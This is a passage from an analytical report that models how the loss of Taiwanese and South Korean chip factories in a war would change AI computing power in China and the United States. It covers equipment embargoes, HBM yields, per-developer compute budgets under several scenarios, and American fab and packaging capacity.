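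According to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that Chinese factories would keep running if his engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over the repairs. He has an interest in saying so, since the bill would cost ASML a great deal of business. @lithos_graphein also opposes the ban and thinks it would hand about 350 scanners, and the data they produce, to the Shanghai company trying to build its own scanners. That company could learn from them how ASML improves its machines.

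CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, however, argues that an abrupt end to ASML's sales or service would reduce capacity at CXMT and at YMTC, China's main maker of storage chips. Fouquet and @lithos_graphein argue that the machines would not stop, but neither claims that yields would stay the same. Their view and CSIS's would both fit a fall in yields within months, followed by a slow recovery as Chinese technicians learned the work.

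CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected sanctions, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Chinese factories are also upgrading their older scanners, which could recover a meaningful amount of advanced capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. These preparations would help most with machines and least with photoresist and specialised parts.

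Some supplies would probably get through an embargo, too. Some component makers, such as the Swiss valve company VAT, are in countries that do not control these exports. According to IO+, decrees that China issued in 2026 allow it to severely punish foreign companies that drop contracts because of another country's sanctions. The MATCH Act as introduced gives allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. A war might make them act faster, but Chinese factories would probably use any delay to stock up.

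### The effect on accelerator output

SMIC could make up for a fall in logic yields by using more wafers. If the defect density doubled as in the table, making all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 4,900 wafers a month instead of about 2,800, which is still only about a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity.

CXMT has no such margin in HBM. It may also be less used to working without American suppliers, because as of September 2025 the US government had not put it on the list of companies that need special licences. If worse machines cut the chance of each layer in an eight-layer stack working from 95 to 90 per cent, the share of good stacks would fall from 66 to 43 per cent, and CXMT would produce about a third less HBM from the same wafers.

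At first this would reduce computing power relatively little. Huawei would make about 155,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 instead of 240,000, a loss of about 42,000 H100e. That is 8 per cent of the 500,000 H100e that Huawei could make that year without foreign HBM. The share is small because most of its chips would be 950PRs with ordinary memory. The example leaves out any weeks in which a production line stops altogether.

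The larger loss would come from stopping CXMT's expansion. If CXMT could not get beyond the 30,000 HBM wafers a month that Wang and colleagues forecast for the end of 2026, Huawei could make about 350,000 H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028 instead of 700,000, by the earlier wafer calculation. CXMT might still expand somewhat with its stockpiled tools, and it could convert ordinary memory lines to HBM if it had enough etching and stacking machines. On these assumptions, an embargo would do more damage in its second and third years than in its first.

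### War damage and military orders

There is little evidence on how much damage mainland factories would suffer in a war. McKinney and Harris proposed Taiwanese strikes on them but did not estimate the effect. SMIC's Shanghai plants are on the coast, while CXMT's main site is inland at Hefei. A long power cut would ruin many of the wafers in progress, so a missile could stop production without hitting a cleanroom. Under an embargo, factories would also struggle to replace damaged machines.

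Military orders would probably fall mainly on older production lines, because weapons use many less advanced chips, as the House Select Committee on the CCP notes. These orders would not take SMIC's advanced capacity away from Huawei, but the older lines would compete with the advanced ones for photoresist, spare parts and engineers. The armed forces might also want accelerators. If the government reserved a quarter of new Ascend chips for the military, commercial developers would lose about three times as much computing power in the first year as from the fall in HBM yields in the example above.

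## A worked calculation for one developer, and the comparison with American ones

Suppose a Chinese developer has 100,000 H100e when the Taiwanese and South Korean factories stop. That size is realistic, since the site DeepSeek plans in Inner Mongolia would come to about 80,000 H100e. Suppose also that the developer's chips come from the four channels in the same proportions as in ChinaTalk's national count for the end of 2025. It then has 16,000 H100e of legal imports, 16,000 of smuggled chips, 32,000 of domestic chips and 36,000 that it rents abroad. The first three groups, which total 64,000 H100e, are inside China.

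### The formula

The developer's budget one year later is the sum of three parts:

**Budget = surviving stock in China + share of new chips + offshore compute still reachable**

In symbols, B = (1 − f) × D + s × N + O, where:

- D is the stock in China, 64,000 H100e at the start.
- f is the share of chips that fail for good each year. The calculation assumes 5 per cent, the middle of the three rates used earlier.
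- N is the number of new H100e that Chinese factories make in the year.
- s is the developer's share of them. The calculation assumes one twenty-eighth (3.6 per cent), because 100,000 is that fraction of the national stock of 2.8 million.
- O is offshore compute. It is 34,200 H100e after a year of failures if the developer keeps its access, and zero if it does not.

For the following year, the new stock in China takes the place of D.

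The value of N depends on which chips Huawei can still make. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 give three components:

1. 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use ordinary Chinese memory: 750,000 × 0.5 = 375,000 H100e.
2. 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use the foreign HBM stockpile: 430,000 × 0.77 = 331,000 H100e.
3. 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM: 240,000 × 0.5 = 120,000 H100e.

All three together come to about 830,000 H100e, which applies if the factories stop while Huawei still has its stockpile. The total is about 500,000 without the 910Cs, and 120,000 if only chips with Chinese HBM are counted. The estimate for 2026 also includes 80,000 chips with newly smuggled HBM, but that supply would end if South Korea's factories were lost.

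With 500,000 H100e of new chips, the developer keeps 60,800 of its 64,000 H100e in China, receives 17,900 and still has 34,200 offshore. Its budget after one year is 112,900 H100e.

| New Chinese chips in the year (H100e) | Developer's share | Budget with offshore | Budget without offshore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830,000 (stockpile still usable) | 29,600 | 124,600 | 90,400 |
| 500,000 (stockpile spent) | 17,900 | 112,900 | 78,700 |
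| 120,000 (Chinese HBM only) | 4,300 | 99,300 | 65,100 |

A developer that kept its offshore chips would therefore have about as much computing power after a year as before, or more. If it lost them, its computing power would fall by 10 to 35 per cent. The middle row best fits a war in 2027 or later, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used up its stockpile by then. The bottom row is a better guide to work that needs fast memory.

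The calculation leaves out chips from Cambricon, Alibaba and the other Chinese designers. These chips make up about a fifth of the domestic stock, so they might add another 5,000 H100e to the developer's budget in the first year, minus any still made in foreign foundries.

### Three years of blockade, destruction or seizure

A forecast over three years needs more assumptions, and most of them are rough:

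- **Chinese output without an embargo** is 500,000 H100e in the first year, 775,000 in the second and 1,075,000 in the third. Production of the 950PR stays constant, and output with Chinese HBM grows as in the earlier wafer calculation for 2026 to 2028.
- **Chinese output under an equipment embargo** is 460,000 H100e every year. Worse HBM yields cost 8 per cent at once, and CXMT cannot expand.
- **The blockade** lasts one year. Smuggling of accelerators and HBM then resumes at about 340,000 H100e a year, close to ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's recent estimates.
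- **Destruction** stops all supply from Taiwan and South Korea for the full three years.
- **Seizure** yields nothing for two years. In the third, if there is no embargo, China runs 2,500 wafers a month on captured 7-nanometre lines, enough for about 700,000 H100e.
- **Without a war**, smuggling continues and legal imports stay at zero, because Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November 2026. Offshore compute either stops growing, as the new American rule intends, or doubles every year.

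The table gives the developer's budget in thousands of H100e. The figures in brackets assume that it loses all offshore access at the start.

| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war, offshore doubles yearly | 163 | 270 | 458 |
| No war, no offshore growth | 125 (91) | 159 (126) | 201 (170) |
| Blockade, no embargo | 113 (79) | 147 (115) | 190 (159) |
| Blockade, embargo | 111 (77) | 134 (102) | 156 (125) |
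| Destruction, no embargo | 113 (79) | 135 (102) | 167 (136) |
| Destruction, embargo | 111 (77) | 122 (90) | 133 (102) |
| Seizure, no embargo | 113 (79) | 135 (102) | 192 (161) |
| Seizure, embargo | 111 (77) | 122 (90) | 133 (102) |

What has happened to the factories hardly matters in the first year, because the developer gets nothing from them in any of the cases. By the third year, the developer has between 133,000 and 192,000 H100e if it keeps its offshore chips.

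Seizure without an embargo looks best for China but is the least likely combination. It would require something like the takeover that Collins and Erickson imagined, in which foreign suppliers keep working with the new owners. With an embargo, seizure gives the same result as destruction. The blockade figures are probably a little too high, because TSMC would need time to restart and would serve American customers first.

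The size of the loss depends heavily on how fast the developer's offshore compute would have grown without a war. If it had stopped growing, destroying the factories would leave the developer with 10 per cent less computing power after one year and 17 per cent less after three. If offshore compute had doubled every year, the gaps would be 31 and 64 per cent. A developer that also lost its offshore chips and faced an embargo would have 78 per cent less computing power than if its offshore compute had kept doubling.

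Doubling is a plausible assumption, since Tencent's reported lease from Oracle alone would add about a quarter to ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese offshore compute. But the new American licensing rule may stop such deals. Chinese developers would then lose less compute in a war, because the rule would already have denied them some of it.

The embargo could be much worse than the table assumes. If SMIC could finish the wafers already in production but start no more, the developer would have 107,000 H100e after one year and 96,000 after three, including its offshore chips. The effect would take time to reach data centres because SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

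### Training and serving users

The developer has to divide its computing power between training new models and serving existing users. In ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, 431,000 H100e go to inference and 128,000 to training, so about 77 per cent of the working chips serve users. At the same split, the developer uses 77,000 H100e to serve users and 23,000 for training.

If the developer loses its offshore chips, it has 78,700 H100e after a year. If it keeps serving the same users in the same way, only 1,700 H100e are left for training. Its total computing power has fallen by 21 per cent, but the amount available for training has fallen by 93 per cent. A developer that kept its offshore chips would have 35,900 H100e for training, over 50 per cent more than before.

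Growth in use would make the choice harder. ChinaTalk also modelled 2026 with inference demand doubling, growing fivefold or growing tenfold while training stayed the same. Doubled demand would require about 1.8 times as many chips, and fivefold growth about 4 times as many. If demand doubled, the developer would need 177,000 H100e after a year. Of the cases in the table, only the one with fast offshore growth and no war comes close to that number. In a war, the developer would probably have to limit free use, raise prices or offer smaller models.

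It could also keep its inference chips busier. ChinaTalk assumes that they are busy 55 per cent of the time, within a range of 40 to 70 per cent. Raising this to 70 per cent would let the developer serve the same users with 60,500 H100e and free 16,500 for training. Users would notice slower answers at busy times.

Better software might help even more. Epoch AI cites measurements by SemiAnalysis in which an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. A developer that had been running its models inefficiently could make up for losing all its offshore chips with a gain that large. But the largest developers have probably made most of the easy improvements already, since computing power in China has been scarce for years.

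Losing offshore chips would particularly hurt training, because of their quality. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers need their best chips for training, such as the H800 and smuggled Blackwells. H800s make up about a quarter of the legal imports, so the developer has about 4,000 H100e of them, plus 16,000 H100e of smuggled chips. If all of its offshore chips are also good enough for training, losing access to them would cut its supply of strong training chips from 56,000 H100e to 20,000.

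### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the case where the factories are destroyed, there is no embargo and the developer keeps its offshore chips. With no assumption changed, the budget is 113,000 H100e after one year and 167,000 after three. The rows are ordered by the spread after three years, and budgets are again in thousands of H100e.

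| Assumption | Range tried | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of new chips | 1% to 10% | 100–145 | 108–312 |
| What Huawei makes | Only chips with Chinese HBM, or 2.4 million H100e of 950PRs in year 3 | 99–113 | 128–239 |
| Equipment embargo | Halves output, or none | 103–113 | 109–167 |
| Real usefulness of Ascends | Half their rated speed, or all of it | 89–113 | 112–167 |
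| Offshore access | Lost or kept | 79–113 | 136–167 |
| Chip failures | 10% to 1% a year | 108–117 | 151–180 |
| Smuggled stock | ChinaTalk's estimate or Epoch AI's | 113–120 | 167–173 |

The developer's share of new chips has the largest effect in both the first and third years. Offshore access ranks second in the first year but fifth in the third, because by then Chinese factories have supplied more chips than the developer ever rented abroad. There are no good measurements of the chip failure rate, but it has little effect.

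The range for Huawei's choice of chips is wide because SMIC could make far more 950PRs if it devoted enough wafers to them. The upper figure assumes 20,000 wafers a month by the third year. The extra 950PRs would be much less useful for generating long answers than for reading prompts, so the upper figure overstates the developer's gain.

If we count Ascends at half their rated speed, the starting budget also falls, from 100,000 to 84,000 H100e, and the developer's real computing power grows by about a third over the three years instead of two thirds. Half is only a guess.

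### Rationing among Chinese developers

The assumed share of 3.6 per cent means that each developer gets new chips in proportion to what it already has. A government in wartime might divide them differently, and Chinese chips are already unevenly spread. DeepSeek's plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would take two thirds of the 240,000 that Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can support in 2026. The developer in this example would compete with everyone else for the remaining 80,000 at most.

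Beijing might favour a few developers because scattered chips are poorly suited to large training runs. Blablová and Rahman argued in 2025 that Chinese chips could not support the largest runs partly because they were spread across many developers and often defective. Putting most new chips in one place would help the chosen developer train a large model but leave fewer for the others. The hypothetical developer would have 312,000 H100e after three years if it received 10 per cent of new chips, but only 108,000, barely more than it started with, if it received 1 per cent.

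Reserving a quarter of new Ascends for the armed forces, as in the earlier example, would cut the developer's first-year allocation from 17,900 to 13,400 H100e. This cut is much smaller than the gap between a favoured developer's allocation and a neglected one's.

The government could go further and take over chips that developers already own. There were 1.8 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025, although this includes many weak chips in different cities. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. Epoch AI's figure of about 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025 supports this, if one excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Pooling everything in China would therefore give one developer about as much computing power as one leading American company,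 and leave other Chinese developers with almost none.

### What American developers would lose

American developers start with far more chips, but nearly all their new ones come from Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world's stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based publication, reports that five large American cloud companies expect to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $70 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. After the loss of TSMC and the Korean memory makers, most of the chips the American companies planned to buy would not be made.

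The same formula works for an American developer with 100,000 H100e if N is zero. It would have 95,000 H100e after one year and 86,000 after three. The table below compares this with a future without war, using the five American cloud companies, which owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 14 million H100e. Without a war, Nvidia's output would grow from 23 million H100e in 2026 to an assumed 50 million in 2027 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly 100 million in 2028. If the five companies kept taking 71 per cent of that output, their stock would grow to roughly 130 million H100e, about nine times its starting size.

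| Developer starting with 100,000 H100e | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years, no war | about 920,000 | 201,000 to 458,000 |
| After 3 years, factories destroyed | 86,000 | 167,000 |
| Loss compared with no war | 91% | 17% to 64% |

An American developer would lose a much larger share of its planned growth than the Chinese one, but every leading American developer is larger than the one in the table. OpenAI's computing power would shrink from 1.7 million H100e to about 1.5 million over the three years. That would still be nine times the Chinese developer's, down from 17 times at the start.

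American companies would also have chips on the way, and those that had already left Taiwan would count toward their stock. CoreWeave takes between five weeks and three months to put new chips into service. At that pace, between 2 and 6 million H100e of Nvidia chips would be on the way at the end of 2026. Some would still be in Taiwanese server factories, but even the lower figure is more than twice what Huawei expects to make in all of 2026.

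American developers could gain a little more computing power if foreign cloud companies cut off their Chinese customers. That would free about a million H100e for others, only about 7 per cent of what the five American companies already own.

### The case that China would gain ground

The argument that China would benefit rests on the two countries' relative computing power. Before a war, the United States adds computing power much faster. IFP estimated that without American exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Using generous assumptions about Huawei's output, McGuire expected the computing power Huawei produces to fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. If Taiwan's factories stopped, China would immediately be adding computing power faster, because Huawei would still be making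 chips and Nvidia would have almost none.

The analyst Claus Aasholm made an early version of this case in *What if China doesn't want TSMC's factories* (2024). He asked who would benefit if Taiwan's whole chip industry disappeared, and suggested that China might prefer to destroy it. He wrote that he was no expert in geopolitics and had no sign that such a plan existed.

Aasholm's best-known number does not add up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*, he put Taiwan at 22 per cent of the world's chip capacity, South Korea at 28 per cent and China at 12 per cent, and said that China's share would rise to about a third if the other two were lost. But 12 out of the remaining 50 is 24 per cent, and China would need to start with about 17 per cent to reach a third. He also expected China's share to keep growing after the war, and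 may have included some of that growth.

Those shares cover every kind of chip, including the older ones in cars and washing machines. For logic chips made at 16 nanometres or finer, Evertiq gives Taiwan 68 per cent of capacity in 2023, the United States 12, South Korea 11 and China 8. Without Taiwan and South Korea, China would have 38 per cent of what remained, more than Aasholm's third, but the United States would have 57 per cent. Much of the American capacity belongs to Intel, which mainly makes its own processors.

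China's share of older capacity is likely to grow further. Tom's Hardware's *China could be the world's top semiconductor foundry hub by 2030* reports a forecast that China will have 30 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking capacity by 2030, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. More older capacity would help China keep its car, appliance and weapons makers supplied in a war, but it would do little for AI developers because factories that make older types of chip cannot make accelerators.

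In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out that American controls have already cut China off from most of TSMC's best output, so the United States would lose more of it in a war. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they might see cutting off Taiwan's chips as a way to slow those companies down. The incentive would be strongest before TSMC's American factories could work on their own. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think politics would matter more than chips in any decision to attack, and that Beijing may consider the American talk of decisive AI overblown.

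Their premise was more accurate in 2025 than it is for a war in 2027, because Chinese companies have since leased many more Nvidia chips abroad, and TSMC makes those too. If offshore compute keeps doubling, the hypothetical Chinese developer loses 64 per cent of its planned computing power, which is a lot to give up to slow down a rival. The new American rule on remote access makes that loss smaller, because it takes away some of the computing power that China would otherwise lose in a war.

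The Council on Foreign Relations describes the same dependence but doubts that chips motivate Beijing. It points out that the proposed ban on foreign foundries would make little sense if Beijing wanted TSMC for itself. It concludes that the United States has the most to lose and should tell both American voters and Beijing so.

### How far the balance would shift

Total stocks show the balance better than any share of capacity. The American figures below cover only the five cloud companies, so they leave out smaller clouds and the chips that AI companies own. They also include some chips that the five companies rent to Chinese customers.

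| | Five American companies | Chips inside China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 14 million H100e | 1.8 million H100e | 8 to 1 |
| 3 years later, no war | about 130 million | 4.8 million | 27 to 1 |
| 3 years later, factories destroyed at the start | 12 million | 3.8 million | 3 to 1 |

By this measure, China would have fewer chips than it would have had in peace, but it would gain a lot of ground on the United States. American companies would still have about three times as much computing power as China, even if they could make no new accelerators for three years.

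A later war would favour the United States more. If the factories stopped at the end of 2026, the American companies would already have received most of that year's 23 million H100e from Nvidia. The ratio would be about 10 to 1 when production stopped and 5 to 1 three years later. Each year of normal production adds more to the American stock than China could make in several years.

How long China would need to catch up depends on its memory industry. If Chinese factories stayed at about 1.1 million H100e a year after the third year, and the United States made none, the two countries' stocks would become equal nearly ten years after the loss. If Huawei reached even the lower end of Epoch AI's rough scenario for 2030, 12 million H100e in a year, one year's output would be enough to catch up. That scenario was optimistic even in peacetime, and an equipment embargo would delay it much further.

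### What the United States could build without Taiwan

The case that China would fall behind assumes that the United States and its allies could rebuild chip production, while China could not easily replace its foreign equipment. The main American sites already exist or are under construction:

| Site | Status at the end of 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first factory | 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, including dies for Nvidia | Packaging still in Taiwan |
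| TSMC Arizona, second factory | Equipment going in; production due in the second half of 2027 | Same |
| TSMC Arizona, third factory | Equipment due from September 2027 | Probably no output until late 2028 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Two factories, with Tesla as the first major customer | Support from South Korea |
| Intel, Arizona and Ohio | Expanding | Few outside customers |
| Micron | HBM maker | Much of its memory comes from Taiwan and Japan |

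The TSMC dates come from IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The late-2028 date for the third factory assumes about a year from installing machines to full production, as TrendForce reported in December 2025. More advanced chips may take longer.

According to Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, current projects should raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still make only about 10 per cent of the world's output. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see little chance of real independence from Taiwan before 2030, and the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new factories will be ready before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

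These doubts are well founded if the aim is to replace everything TSMC makes for Nvidia. Making more than Huawei would be far easier. Take Nvidia's B300, which has two logic dies and counts as 3.4 H100e. Assume that a wafer has room for 60 of its dies and that 60 per cent of them work:

1. Each wafer gives 36 good dies, enough for 18 chips, or about 61 H100e.
2. Matching Huawei's 500,000 H100e a year would take about 8,200 wafers, or 700 a month.
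3. The memory would come to about 1 per cent of the HBM the world makes in 2026, since Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52 per cent of it to make 23 million H100e.

The Arizona site can probably make far more than 700 wafers a month. Apple expects it to make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to Mint's *'No more wafers'*. Assuming 500 good phone-sized chips per wafer, that would take about 17,000 wafers a month. The government could order the site to make accelerators instead, although Apple, AMD and others have booked its capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) describes all four planned factories there as fully booked.

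The obstacle is packaging. In July 2026, TSMC made some of the first Nvidia GB300 chips in Arizona but still had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). In December, TSMC was still doing all its advanced packaging in Asia. Without Taiwan, the Arizona factory would produce wafers that nobody could package into accelerators.

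TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona. The American company GlobalFoundries will also make interposers for TSMC in New York State, but it will not increase production until the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. Intel, TSMC's main rival in packaging, might help sooner, but engineers design each interposer for one processor, so Nvidia would have to adapt its chips to Intel's process and test them again.

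Memory could become a second obstacle if South Korea's factories were also lost, because Micron would have to supply the HBM without its plants in Taiwan. Its Japanese plants would need to make only a small part of the world's current HBM output for the United States to stay ahead of Huawei, but far more to restore near-normal supply.

If American packaging started in the third year and handled 10,000 wafers a month, it would add about 7 million H100e that year. That would bring the American stock to about 19 million H100e, five times the Chinese stock instead of three times. A delay of a year or two in packaging would therefore determine how much China caught up, but at these rates China would still not overtake the United States.
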